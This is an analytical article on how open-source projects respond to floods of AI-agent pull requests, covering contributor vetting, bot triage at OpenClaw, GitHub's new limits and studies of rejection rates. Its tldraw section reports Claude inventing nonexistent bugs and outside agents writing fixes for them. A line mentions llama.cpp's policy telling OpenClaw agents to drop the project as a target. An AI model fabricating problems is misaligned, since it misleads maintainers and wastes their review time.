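Robles and German worry that because people tend to form relationships with people like themselves, maintainers may vouch for people like themselves, and the next generation of maintainers will come from that group. But Hashimoto says in the FAQ quoted by It's FOSS that getting vouched for shouldn't be difficult. For his own projects, contributors only need to introduce themselves and describe how they'd like to contribute.

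If a newcomer with no history can pass that easily, Vouch is hardly a reputation system. It mostly makes people write a paragraph before they can take up a reviewer's time, although Bathija calls it the open-source equivalent of a sender reputation score. The best argument for it is probably that this requirement restores a little of the effort that agents removed. An agent can write the paragraph too, and Ghostty's rule against this depends on maintainers noticing, but a fake introduction takes much less time to read than a fake bug fix. And if the person who sent OpenClaw 106 pull requests in a day had done the same at Ghostty without a vouch, a bot would have closed all of them.

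## The case for judging each change and staying open

OpenClaw has no list of vouched contributors, and anyone can send it a pull request, whichever agent wrote the code. In April, its contributing guide had a heading that welcomed "AI/Vibe-Coded PRs", and in August its front page still welcomed AI-assisted pull requests. (Vibe coding means having an AI write a program from plain-language requests, often without reading the code.) The maintainers can't read every pull request, but they would like to choose by the change itself and the thought behind it, regardless of the sender's record.

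### Prompt requests

In the interview with GitHub, Steinberger said he calls pull requests "prompt requests". If someone types one sentence into an agent and forwards the result, that sentence may be the only part that came from a person. The maintainers can learn from it that somebody wanted a feature or ran into a bug. The code is one attempt to add the feature or fix the bug, and the maintainers can use their own agents to make another.

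On this view, a pull request can be useful even when its code is bad. Lehman said OpenClaw was the first project where he had seen it become normal for maintainers to edit incoming pull requests: "You just make it right." The usual practice is to list the problems and wait for the author to fix them, which works badly if the author can't read the code. The non-developers whose first contributions OpenClaw merged had used an agent to create the pull request and then finished it with the maintainers.

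Koc didn't say how many of these contributions there were, and he described only the ones that were merged, so his account doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. But a filter based on past contributions would have stopped all of these people, because they had none. Ghostty would have let them introduce themselves but would also have expected them to explain their code without help from AI.

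Steinberger has a looser test. "Nobody cares if you wrote the code or not," he said, as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. He asks for transcripts, the record of a contributor's conversation with their agent, because they show how the person arrived at the change. Two people can submit the same ten lines, one after typing "fix this" and accepting the first answer, the other after asking what else the change would affect and rejecting two worse versions. He also likes screenshots, which can show that the contributor tested the change. The maintainers used to look at how many merged pull requests a person had, until people began copying other contributors' work to raise their counts.

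Transcripts have weaknesses too. An agent can invent one as easily as it can write a polished description, and a real one may be much longer than the change. It may also contain passwords or private files that the agent read. OpenClaw's review guide, published by July, makes contributors responsible for removing them from their evidence. Its list of useful evidence includes test output, screenshots, recordings and logs, but not transcripts. Transcripts are probably better for judging what someone intended than whether the code works.

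AutoGPT, an older open-source project for building AI agents, also accepts agents' work if it comes with evidence. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle describes such contributions as "somebody else paying for your compute". AutoGPT requires tests covering 80% of the backend code. It also requires a test plan, and the wording of that requirement prompts many agents to load an instruction file, start the app and try the change.

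According to the same article, AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get ones that work and don't fit the project's plans. Evidence of testing doesn't show whether the maintainers want a feature.

### The path of one pull request

Kip is an AI agent that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, for Ben Welsh. It has its own GitHub account and blog. In *The Clawtributor*, Kip (2026) announced on 17 September its first merged pull request to OpenClaw. Long names in a list of stored secrets had been running into the next column. The fix shortens them on desktop screens and shows the full name in a pop-up label. The work started with a screenshot, which led to a bug report and then a few lines of styling code with browser tests.

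The post doesn't describe the review, but OpenClaw's July guide explains what happens to a pull request like this one. Barnacle, the bot that applies fixed rules, can label it, comment on it or close it if:

- the description is mostly empty or doesn't explain the problem;
- there is no useful evidence;
- it changes only documentation, tests, code structure or build systems, and has no link showing a maintainer's involvement;
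- the feature seems to belong in a plugin or on ClawHub, OpenClaw's site for add-ons;
- it includes unrelated work;
- its author has more than 20 open pull requests.

Kip's fix came with tests, and the account had only four other pull requests open. One of those four adds a build for another type of processor to the project's automated checks, so Barnacle might require a maintainer's involvement before letting it through.

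Barnacle's limit would also have caught the person who sent 106 pull requests in a day. With a median gap of three seconds between pull requests, the twenty-first could have arrived about a minute after the first. But the limit applies only to open pull requests, so an author can still send hundreds over time if the maintainers merge or close them quickly enough.

ClawSweeper, an AI reviewer, then uses Codex to compare the change with the project's current code. OpenClaw's *clawsweeper*, a description of the system from November, lists a ten-minute limit for each review. Codex has no permission to change anything on GitHub while it reviews. ClawSweeper posts its findings in a single comment, which it edits after later reviews. Authors get a list of "rank-up moves" that could improve their rating, and guidance on any proof they still need to provide. For a visual fix like Kip's, the guide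 recommends before and after screenshots. After updating the pull request, authors can ask for another review.

Another automated job may mark a pull request as stale after 14 days without activity and close it after 7 more. If a maintainer has been assigned, the pull request goes stale 27 days after it was opened, regardless of activity, and then closes after 7 days without activity. These rules apply whether the contributor or a maintainer needs to act next, so a good pull request can be closed because no maintainer reviewed it.

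A person makes the final decision to merge. The guide describes a positive ClawSweeper result as supporting evidence, not approval. In July, maintainers could use commands to have the bot repair a pull request or merge it automatically once it met the conditions, but OpenClaw had retired both commands by November.

This system still takes some account of the sender. ClawSweeper can close an outsider's low-rated pull request if the proof never arrived and the branch has been idle for 14 days. It can also close one that an outsider has abandoned for 30. It leaves maintainers' own pull requests open unless the current code already does what they propose, and people with write access get faster reviews. (Since 15 October, maintainers' new pull requests have at least received the same single automatic review as everybody else's.)

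### Which parts existed in February?

ClawSweeper didn't exist when pull requests peaked. According to ecosyste.ms, its repository dates from 23 April, about two months after Bathija's February figure and 15 days before the post. The start dates of Barnacle's rules are less clear. AI review is older than ClawSweeper. Under the April contributing guide, contributors were supposed to run Codex's review on their own computers if it didn't start on GitHub, and to treat its findings as required work. This applied to code written by humans too.

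ClawSweeper quickly reduced the backlog. Remote OpenClaw's *What Is ClawSweeper?* (2026) copied the bot's public figures on 25 April, about 36 hours after the repository appeared. By then, the bot had closed 3,907 issues and pull requests, and 13,502 were still open, including 5,082 pull requests. By 1 May, the main repository had 6,756 open items. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) shows that 7,634 of the 7,685 open items across three repositories had received a review within the previous week.

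If Bathija collected the data after this clear-out, the 9.3% would not change, as long as it is a share of all pull requests opened. The rate among decided pull requests would be lower, because the clear-out turned thousands of undecided items into rejections.

The number of grounds for closing has also grown. In the spring there were five, according to Remote OpenClaw's *How ClawSweeper Closes OpenClaw Issues Without Closing the Wrong Things*. They included changes the project had already made and bugs nobody could reproduce, but not missing proof. By November there were ten, along with separate rules for special cases, such as pull requests that change more than 50,000 lines.

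### How many get merged now

By autumn, OpenClaw was merging about eleven times as many pull requests as in February. Trendshift's figures for the 61 days to 15 November average 519 a day but vary from 992 on 16 October to 264 on 7 November.

Trendshift doesn't count how many were opened, and there doesn't seem to be a matching figure elsewhere. GitHub's numbering allows a rough estimate, because a project's bug reports and pull requests share one sequence. OpenClaw (2026) publishes ClawSweeper's queue, and on 25 July it included number 113,821. Kip's merged pull request, opened by 17 September at the latest, is number 149,108. That makes at least 35,287 new items in 54 days, or about 650 a day, including bug reports. (By the same arithmetic, the oldest of Kip's four waiting pull requests, number 105,550, had been open for about two months.)

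If new items kept arriving at that rate in the autumn, the 519 merges a day would equal 79% of them. If twice as many arrived, the figure would be 40%. Either way, the overall merge rate was probably several times the 9.3% in Bathija's study.

Outsiders may not have benefited at all. If maintainers merged all their own pull requests but still only 9.3% of outsiders', they would have to open at least 505 of the 650 new items each day to reach 519 merges. In May, OpenClaw listed 45 people with maintainer access, so each would need to open about eleven a day.

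With agents, maintainers could have produced much of the later volume themselves. OpenClaw's activity report for 25 May shows 242 pull requests opened and 176 merged across the organisation's repositories. It credits Steinberger alone with 148, but as with the 11 May report, it isn't clear whether he opened or merged them. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, part of the notes for a summer release, classes 6,364 of 17,675 pull requests and commits (36%) as maintainer and internal changes, such as tests, refactors and release work. Maintainers are likely to do this work themselves, but the notes sort changes by type, not by author. The later volume shows that OpenClaw has become very good at merging code, but not how much of that code came from outside.

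### Hugging Face's token donations

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar problem with Transformers, its code library for loading and running them. In March, a maintainer told colleagues, "I think we need to do something drastic." Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes what they tried. The project was a collaboration with OpenClaw, and Koc worked on it, so it isn't independent support for OpenClaw's approach.

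The team used a language model to sort 772 AI-written pull requests from between June 2025 and April 2026. New features made up 42%, bug fixes 39%, documentation 13% and other chores the rest. The monthly number rose from about 44 in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April. (OpenClaw received that many in about eight hours in February.)

Hugging Face considered filtering by account age or previously merged work, but didn't want to shut out newcomers. Many of the contributors were students or junior developers who thought they were helping and couldn't tell that their agent's work was poor. The team added clearer warnings and progressive enforcement to its contributing guide, and says this helped considerably.

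It also proposed treating agents' pull requests as "token donations". Someone has paid for an agent to look through the code, and the agent may have found a real fault even if its fix is wrong. When many pull requests try to repair the same part of the library, the maintainers learn that it probably needs attention. This extends Steinberger's idea of a prompt request from a single contribution to many. It's unclear how many are useful, though, because Hugging Face describes most of them as noise without giving a share, and the 772 were sorted by subject rather than quality.

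To find the useful part, the team grouped related pull requests. One tool links those that refer to the same bug report or have similar code or descriptions. In one case, 39 people had sent nearly the same refactor for different models, and a single pull request could have replaced them all. Another tool, from OpenClaw, also compares the files each change touches. The two tools disagreed about borderline cases, and an agent with access to both grouped the pull requests better than either tool alone.

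The team then made a copy of Transformers and had agents try to merge every open pull request into it. An agent would take a group, try to combine the changes, run checks and decide whether the result was valid. In one batch, the agent merged six bug fixes in a row, running checks after each. In another batch, it gave up on one change because the library had since changed, and reversed a different one because it failed the checks. Some groups were unnecessary. For example, three people had tried to add a feature that Transformers already had.

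To find out whether hundreds of these merges had broken anything, Hugging Face ran three small language models on three standard tests, using first the original library and then the merged copy. All nine scores were exactly the same in both:

| Test | SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | Qwen3, 600 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0% | 30% | 10% |
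| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0% | 30% | 15% |

This rules out a fault that stops every model from loading or ruins all of its answers, but not much else. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test used only about 20 questions, though GSM8K alone has more than 1,300. If so, the nine results contain 29 correct answers in total. A fault that spoiled one correct answer in every 20 would have a 23% chance of missing all 29, since 0.95²⁹ is about 0.23. The two scores of zero couldn't have fallen. Guessing would get about 25% on the two multiple-choice tests, so some of these scores may reflect whether a tiny model follows the answer format more than what it knows.

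The tests also ran very little of the merged code. Transformers supports hundreds of kinds of model, and many of the pull requests changed only one. The three models in the test come from two families and handle only text, but the bug fixes were often for models that also handle images or sound. Neither a broken image model nor a bug fix that fixed nothing would have changed any number in the table. Hugging Face acknowledges that this was a high-level check and that it would want to compare the library's full automated tests before using anything like this in production.

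### What staying open costs

In a post that the blogger Manton Reece quoted, Steinberger presents OpenClaw as an experiment in how people would build software "if tokens don't matter". He says the project uses about 100 copies of Codex to review every pull request and issue. On 25 July, OpenClaw's queue was completing about 104 reviews an hour. At that rate, it could review the 3,400 pull requests that arrived each week in February once each in 33 hours, while people would need 567 hours.

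OpenClaw has OpenAI as a donor, but few projects could pay to judge every change. Hugging Face found that running a quality filter over every incoming pull request used up its API subscriptions within hours. According to GitHub, AutoGPT has a review system that starts eight agents and runs the whole program for each pull request, but it now uses the system only on very small or very large changes because of the expense.

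The automation also needs maintenance. On that same day in July, ClawSweeper's reviews were keeping up with demand, but its system for publishing them was not. The oldest result had been waiting for almost 32 hours, and 806 others had failed and needed attention, so a contributor waiting for one of those results would have seen nothing. The project's status page rated the situation critical.

Agents can reduce how much maintainers have to read, but somebody still has to decide what the project should do. OpenClaw has built a rule, off by default, that closes outsiders' pull requests for features that are correct and well tested but that no maintainer has said they want. Rewriting a poor pull request takes more of a maintainer's time than closing it, and the maintainer may be the only person who understands the result. Rewriting seems worth the time when a non-developer has a real problem,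 but it is harder to justify for someone who sent 300 pull requests from an automated factory.

ClawSweeper may also close items that deserved to stay open, though OpenClaw has taken a lot of care to prevent this. The bot is supposed to close an item only when it is highly confident, and it checks that nothing has changed just before doing so. It won't close a pull request as a duplicate if the one it would keep open has no convincing proof or can't be merged cleanly. Maintainers can also protect an item with labels or tell the bot to stop.

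None of this shows how often the bot makes mistakes. OpenClaw's dashboards count closures but not how many were wrong. The closest measure is a regular audit that lists items the system has recorded as closed but that are open on GitHub, some of which may have been reopened because someone objected. If 1% of the bot's first 3,907 closures were wrong, it closed about 39 items by mistake in a day and a half. A first-time contributor whose pull request was among them might not know they could object.

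## The case for limiting outside contributions

OpenClaw's maintainers can treat a stranger's code as a rough draft because their own agents can write another version. The ease of generating code led Steve Ruiz to the opposite policy at tldraw, the company he runs, which makes a digital whiteboard for other developers to build into their apps. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) explains why tldraw decided that January to close outsiders' pull requests automatically.

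He expects his team to use AI tools, and tldraw accepts AI-written code. But he asks why, if writing code has become the easy part, he would want "someone else to write it."

### Why tldraw stopped taking outside code

At first the AI-written pull requests looked good and passed their tests, and tldraw merged some. Then Ruiz noticed that the authors almost always ignored the project's template, and that some abandoned large changes because they hadn't signed the contributor agreement. Some had sent dozens of pull requests to dozens of projects. He repaired one or two with Claude, but thought it would have been easier to generate the change himself.

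Ruiz then began receiving fixes for bugs that didn't exist. The cause was a command he had set up to make Claude turn his hasty one-line notes into full bug reports. When a note was too vague, Claude sometimes invented a bug or a bad solution. Ruiz would have read the report and thrown it away, but outsiders' agents assumed it was correct and wrote the fix. In the past, nobody would have put serious work into such an obviously careless report. Now AI wrote both the report and the fix, and nobody checked whether the report made sense before the work began.

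Ruiz compares this with one of his first contributions, which added arrowheads to the drawing tool Excalidraw. The maintainers closed his first pull request and asked him to discuss the idea. After several rounds of design work to settle how people should pick an arrowhead, he wrote the version they merged. He thinks that with today's tools the discussion would still be necessary, but the final coding would be "almost ceremonial". So he still wants outsiders' bug reports, opinions and design ideas, but he puts the value of their code at "probably less than zero".

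A rough calculation shows how that could be true. Suppose a maintainer needs *r* minutes to review a change and merges a share *p* of outsiders' pull requests. Each merged change then costs *r* ÷ *p* minutes. To make the same change with an agent, the maintainer spends *d* minutes directing it and *r* minutes reviewing the result. Outside code saves time only if

*d* > *r* × (1 ÷ *p* − 1)

If a review takes ten minutes, outside code at OpenClaw's old merge rate of 48% saves time on any change that would take a maintainer more than 11 minutes to produce. At the newer rate of 9.3%, the change would have to take more than 98 minutes. Agents have therefore reduced the value of outside code both by shortening the time a maintainer needs to produce a change and by lowering the merge rate.

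This assumes that maintainers review every pull request and that bad ones take as long as good ones. It also makes Ruiz's argument much weaker for difficult changes. An outsider who has spent a week getting a change right still saves the maintainers a lot of work if they can tell that pull request from the others, though Ruiz thinks they mostly can't.

Other maintainers have reached the same view. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a post to the community behind SciPy, a scientific library for Python, describes newcomers who paste an issue into an agent and submit the result. Its author argues that reviewing their work is just an indirect way of prompting the model. Under Scientific Python's guide, people should not open a pull request if a maintainer could do the work faster than review it. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher (2026) tells people who send him AI-written diagnoses, "I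 too can operate a clanker", using "clanker" to mean an agent.

A maintainer who could fix a bug with an agent in five minutes may still never get round to it. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) remembers when a reported bug might have to wait until his children were asleep and he had nothing to watch. He estimated that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library involved AI. The first AI fixes he saw were wrong, but over the past year they have started landing "in the right ballpark". He was writing in November, ten months after Ruiz, so better models may explain part of their disagreement.

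### From a cap to full closure

Most restrictions are milder than tldraw's. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, lets people without write access have at most three pull requests open at a time. The team can make exceptions for people whose work is consistently good. In a comment under the announcement, Darren Ethier added that the limit now covers drafts too, because some people had been opening several.

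Under a cap, contributors can keep sending pull requests only as fast as maintainers decide on them. If decisions take two weeks, one person can send at most 78 a year. But a cap wouldn't reduce the number of pull requests from a thousand people who send one each. By Bathija's figures, people with five or more pull requests sent at most 11% of OpenClaw's total, so blocking everyone in that group would only have reduced February's 3,400 a week to about 3,030. If a few people were sending hundreds each, as Lehman's account suggests, a cap would help much more.

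Pi is a coding agent that became popular because of OpenClaw, according to Shen's *Counter-intuitive Designs in the pi project*. Under Pi's contribution guide, a bot closes every issue and pull request from a new contributor. Maintainers review the closed issues daily and reopen the worthwhile ones. If a maintainer replies "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), the contributor can send pull requests from then on, while "lgtmi" covers only issues. An issue should fit on one screen and be in the contributor's own words. AI-written code is fine as long as the contributor understands it. Like Ghostty's vouching, this policy makes people explain themselves before they send code, but Pi also applies it to bug reports.

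In June, the free game engine Godot announced that it would require human-written code and limit AI to menial help such as completing a line or writing a search pattern. Contributors must disclose even this help. They also can't use AI to write to maintainers, except to translate their own words. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before attempting a new feature or a significant refactor. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) quotes a later version of the policy, which presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial.

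Godot probably isn't giving up much code it would have accepted. Santra, a games journalist, reports that over its last two release cycles the project merged only 47 pull requests that disclosed AI use, out of about 3,700. Some of those 47 were experiments by Rémi Verschelde, a lead maintainer. The true number could be higher, because Verschelde says maintainers trust a pull request less once it mentions AI, which gives contributors a reason not to disclose it.

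In June, Ladybird, a new web browser, stopped accepting any outside code, as tldraw had. Andreas Kling announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (2026) that only maintainers would introduce code and that the project would close every open public pull request. Outsiders can't send patches through issues or email either. Kling's argument is about trust more than time. He thinks the size of a patch no longer shows good faith, and that in a browser, one well-disguised vulnerability could expose every user. Documenso, which makes document-signing software, also gave security as the reason in *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026), but it still accepts code from a small group it trusts.

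Chiang (2026) objects in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits reduce volume without solving the trust problem. The malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that people already trusted. The xz case also partly supports Kling, because the attacker had earned that trust by sending useful patches for about two years. An attacker can't earn trust this way at a project that takes no outside patches, but could still steal a maintainer's account.

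### What GitHub added

Ruiz wrote that tldraw would stay closed at least until GitHub gave maintainers better control over who can contribute. The first new controls came in February:

| 2026 | New option for maintainers |
| --- | --- |
| February | Turn pull requests off, or accept them only from people with write access |
| June | Limit how many pull requests each person without write access can have open |
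| June | Accept issues only from people with write access |
| August | Apply the pull request limit to all of an organisation's repositories |

Of the two February options, turning pull requests off also hides the old ones, while restricting them leaves everything visible and open to comments (GitHub, 2026). GitHub (2026) introduced the June limit with a list of trusted people who can exceed it. Unlike WooCommerce's cap, the limit doesn't count drafts.

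Maintainers can limit each user to between 1 and 1,000 open pull requests. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, chose 20 for GRASS, a mapping and geographic analysis program, to avoid bothering existing collaborators. Large organisations can set the limit at the organisation level instead of configuring each repository separately (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). GitHub (2026) introduced restrictions on issues twelve days after the pull request limit.

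GitHub set out its thinking in February in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. The title refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where new students arrived each September and learned the customs, until home internet providers began bringing in newcomers all year round. Ashley Wolf, who runs GitHub's open-source programmes, argues that AI has caused a similar influx of pull requests. Wolf said GitHub was considering letting projects require a linked issue before a pull request is opened, and using automated triage to check contributions against a project's guidelines. Wolf also acknowledged that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and gave this as the reason for making them optional.

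By June the plans had changed slightly. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Wolf replaced a promised delete button with archiving, since some organisations have to keep records. GitHub also planned to let projects automatically exempt people with an older account or an earlier merged pull request from the limit, and was looking for ways to catch people who spread their pull requests across hundreds of projects. A limit in each project can't catch them, because someone could have three pull requests open in each of 300 projects without exceeding any of the limits.

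Better controls did not lead tldraw to accept outside pull requests again. In September, *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) still listed it among projects that refuse them and prefer to run their own agents. That fits Ruiz's broader argument, since the controls don't make outsiders' code more valuable to him.

### How common the restrictions are

In May, Hora and Robbes published a study of AI rules in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that weren't forks and had at least 100 commits, including one in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", read the 158 that matched and discarded 45 false positives, such as projects that were themselves about AI. They also looked for separate AI policy files. Of the 118 projects with rules, 60 welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 permitted them without encouraging them and 26 discouraged them. Sixty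 of the 118 required disclosure, and 88 required a person to oversee the work.

In September, Hora and colleagues extended the May study to 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 policies; 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15% forbade it. They point out that the permissive share was 78% in May, so projects don't seem to be turning against AI. But the May study counted projects that *discourage* AI and the September one counted those that *forbid* it, so the different definitions may explain some of the change.

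These policies rarely include the measures described above. Threats to close poor pull requests appear 91 times and threats to ban people 39 times, but only nine policies restrict new or outside contributors. Three limit the number of pull requests and three stop accepting them. The real numbers could be higher because a maintainer can change GitHub's settings without writing an AI policy. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found that 17 of 209 projects (8%) treat newcomers separately.

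Several policies ban OpenClaw by name. The policy for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs OpenClaw-based agents to delete llama.cpp from their list of targets.

### What the restrictions have achieved

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison for any of these measures. GitHub's June post quotes maintainers who like the new limit, including Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, who said it had helped his team want to review pull requests again. The post gives no figures on how the limit affected volume or quality. The SciPy proposal describes that project's AI policy as "somewhat helpful" after a few months, but says the project was still getting quite a few of the pull requests the policy was meant to prevent.

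The best data come from Pi. Ronacher, who works on it, counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outside the company in the 90 days before his post of 24 May. The bot closed 2,504 of them. Maintainers reopened 17%, or 26% counting issues they dealt with in the code without reopening. They eventually merged 60 of the 714 pull requests the bot closed, or about 8%.

These figures partly support Ruiz. If the 26% covers both kinds of item, roughly 30% of the closed issues led to something, several times the rate for pull requests. The comparison favors issues a little, since reopening one is a smaller commitment than merging code. But Pi would have lost those 60 changes, about five a week, if it had closed completely and nobody had redone the work. The figures also can't show how much the gate reduced bad submissions, because Ronacher has no comparison with a period before it.

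### Where new maintainers come from

The main objection to closing a project is that outside contributors often become maintainers. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending patches to projects they cared about. Ruiz learned how Excalidraw worked by having a pull request rejected and trying again. Under tldraw's rules, a newcomer could still join the discussion but couldn't complete a code contribution.

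Robles and German explain that maintainers used to spend time on weak pull requests because the contributor might improve and stay, even if the code had little value. The note-taking project Joplin has stopped doing this for newcomers. It announced in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that it now closes their pull requests without review and accepts only those from long-term contributors. One of the first replies came from somebody who had contributed for a year and didn't know whether they counted as new or long-term.

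Maintainers who favour restrictions reply that overworked maintainers leave too. In February, Verschelde said of Godot's flood of AI-written pull requests, "I don't know how long we can keep it up" (PC Gamer, *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*). In the research that Robles and German review, projects get into trouble for reasons that include both maintainer overload and the failure to keep contributors.

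Staying open to outside contributions doesn't guarantee new maintainers either. Godot's reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching someone, and they lose that reward when a contributor passes their comments to an agent. In its guide, Scientific Python asks people not to use AI on "good first issues", the easy tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Maintainers could have an agent do these tasks in minutes but leave them undone so that a person can learn. Some projects are now dropping the label.

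This makes Godot's approach more promising than full closure for a project that relies on volunteers. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve documentation, and the ban on generated code is meant to ensure that a person learns from the review. But the ban depends on contributors' honesty, and it rules out AI-written fixes of the kind de Icaza now finds useful. A company like tldraw can hire its next maintainers, so it has less to lose by closing. It will take years to see whether closed projects run short of maintainers, and by early December Ladybird had been closed for only six months.

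## What a rejected or merged pull request shows

Whether a project loses much by turning outsiders away depends on how good their contributions are. Bathija's post invites readers to judge OpenClaw's by the low merge rate. But a pull request can fail to merge for several reasons, and most of them aren't faults in the code:

- The code is wrong or fails the project's tests.
- Somebody else has already sent the same change.
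- The maintainers don't want the feature, however well it works.
- Nobody reviews it, and eventually someone closes it.
- A bot closes it under a fixed rule, for example after three weeks of silence.
- It is still open when somebody counts.

Steinberger told GitHub about a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product. A pull request like that can deserve rejection even if its code works.

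Very different projects can therefore have the same merge rate. Suppose maintainers get round to reviewing 30% of their pull requests, 60% of those are original and wanted, and half of those contain sound code. The merge rate is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, even though half of the contributors wrote sound code. A project whose maintainers review everything and find sound code in only 9% also has a merge rate of 9%. (The first calculation assumes that maintainers choose what to review at random. If they start with the most promising pull requests, the ones they never reach are probably worse.)

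Telling these cases apart requires reading the rejected pull requests. Nobody seems to have published a study that does this for OpenClaw, but several research teams have done it for other projects using the AIDev dataset.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had written in 116,211 repositories by 1 August 2025. Most researchers use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because it includes each pull request's comments, reviews and history. A language model has also sorted the pull requests in this subset by purpose, such as feature, bug fix or refactor.

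*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of the pull requests in the smaller set. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) leaves out pull requests that were still open and adds a comparison group of 6,149 pull requests without an agent label, which it treats as human work.

| Author | Pull requests | Merge rate | Decided-only merge rate |
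| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| People | 6,149 (decided only) | no figure | 82.6% |

The average merge rate depends heavily on which pull requests are counted. Codex wrote 65% of them, and without those the rate falls from 71.5% to 51%. A few repositories also supply a large share of the pull requests. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses 19,403 pull requests from the smaller set, and 39.3% of these, about 7,600, came from a single repository, mochilang/mochi. That repository therefore accounts for at least 23% of the smaller set.

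The merge rate also depends on a repository's popularity. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) kept only closed pull requests to repositories with at least 500 stars. Of these 11,048 pull requests, 6,774 (61%) were merged. By Nakashima's counts, the merge rate for closed pull requests to repositories with more than 100 stars is 77%.

### Why agents' pull requests get rejected

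Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests from across the five agents. Thirty-eight were no longer on GitHub, so they read the remaining 562 to find the main reason each was rejected.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| No person reviewed it | 228 |
| Another pull request already made the change | 142 |
| It failed automated tests or wouldn't build | 99 |
| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 34 |
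| The maintainers didn't want the feature | 24 |
| Other | 35 |

About 24% of the pull requests (133) failed because of their code. A maintainer closed one duplicate because a later pull request combined a set of related changes, which sounds more like a team reorganising its own work than strangers racing to fix the same bug.

Three other teams also read rejected pull requests. Peralta and colleagues read 353, after removing those that no person had commented on. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers a total of 306 rejected bug fixes from all the agents except Codex. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejections for each agent, 545 in all. Each team used its own categories, so the grouping here is approximate. The percentages are rounded.

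| Study | Faulty code or failed tests | Another recorded reason | No review or no clear reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peralta and colleagues | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 24% | 36% | 41% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 2% | 29% | 69% |

The share of rejections attributed to faulty code ranges from 2% to 36%, mostly because the teams treated rejections without a stated reason differently. Nakashima's team looked for an explanation in the discussion, while Peralta's also accepted a failed test as evidence. Many of the unexplained rejections could have been for bad code that nobody criticised. But even if all of them were, about three in ten rejections in each sample would still have another recorded cause.

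Some of those other causes also reflect badly on the contribution. In 23 of the cases that Abujadallah and colleagues read, the agent had broken down or produced something unusable. Moving these cases to the first column would lower the share with another reason from 34% to 26%.

Sometimes a pull request is closed by the agent or person who opened it, rather than rejected by a maintainer. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32% of the Devin rejections that Nakashima and colleagues read. Some contributors were only trying out an agent. One closed a pull request, saying it was "just an experiment" to see how Copilot would perform.

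Nakashima's team also read 109 rejected pull requests from the human group, and 62% had no explanation either. Maintainers cited a bug or broken compatibility when rejecting one of the 109 and six of the 545 by agents, about the same rate. They objected to the design in 5.5% of the human group's rejected pull requests and 0.9% of the agents'. These are small numbers, but they aren't evidence that maintainers stay silent only when rejecting AI-written code.

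### Why OpenClaw's merge rate is so much lower

The agents in AIDev were at least six months older than the ones people used on OpenClaw in February 2026. If agent quality decided whether a pull request was merged, OpenClaw should have had the higher merge rate, but its rate was less than 9.3%, compared with 71.5% in AIDev.

Much of the difference probably comes from who sent the pull requests. Codex and Claude Code open them from the developer's own account, and so does Cursor in most cases. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked at reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests in a newer collection built from AIDev. The author was an owner, member or collaborator of the repository for 38% of the comments on Codex's pull requests, 43% for Claude Code and 51% for Cursor. These people were using an agent on a project they already belonged to. (The figures for Copilot and Devin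 are 1% and 7%, but those agents use their own accounts, which hides whoever gave them the task.)

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in the smaller AIDev set were merged within six minutes of being opened. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Only 39.7% of all the agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. This pattern is consistent with developers checking an agent's work on their own computers, then opening a pull request and merging it at once. Such a merge is little evidence of how maintainers would treat the same code from a stranger.

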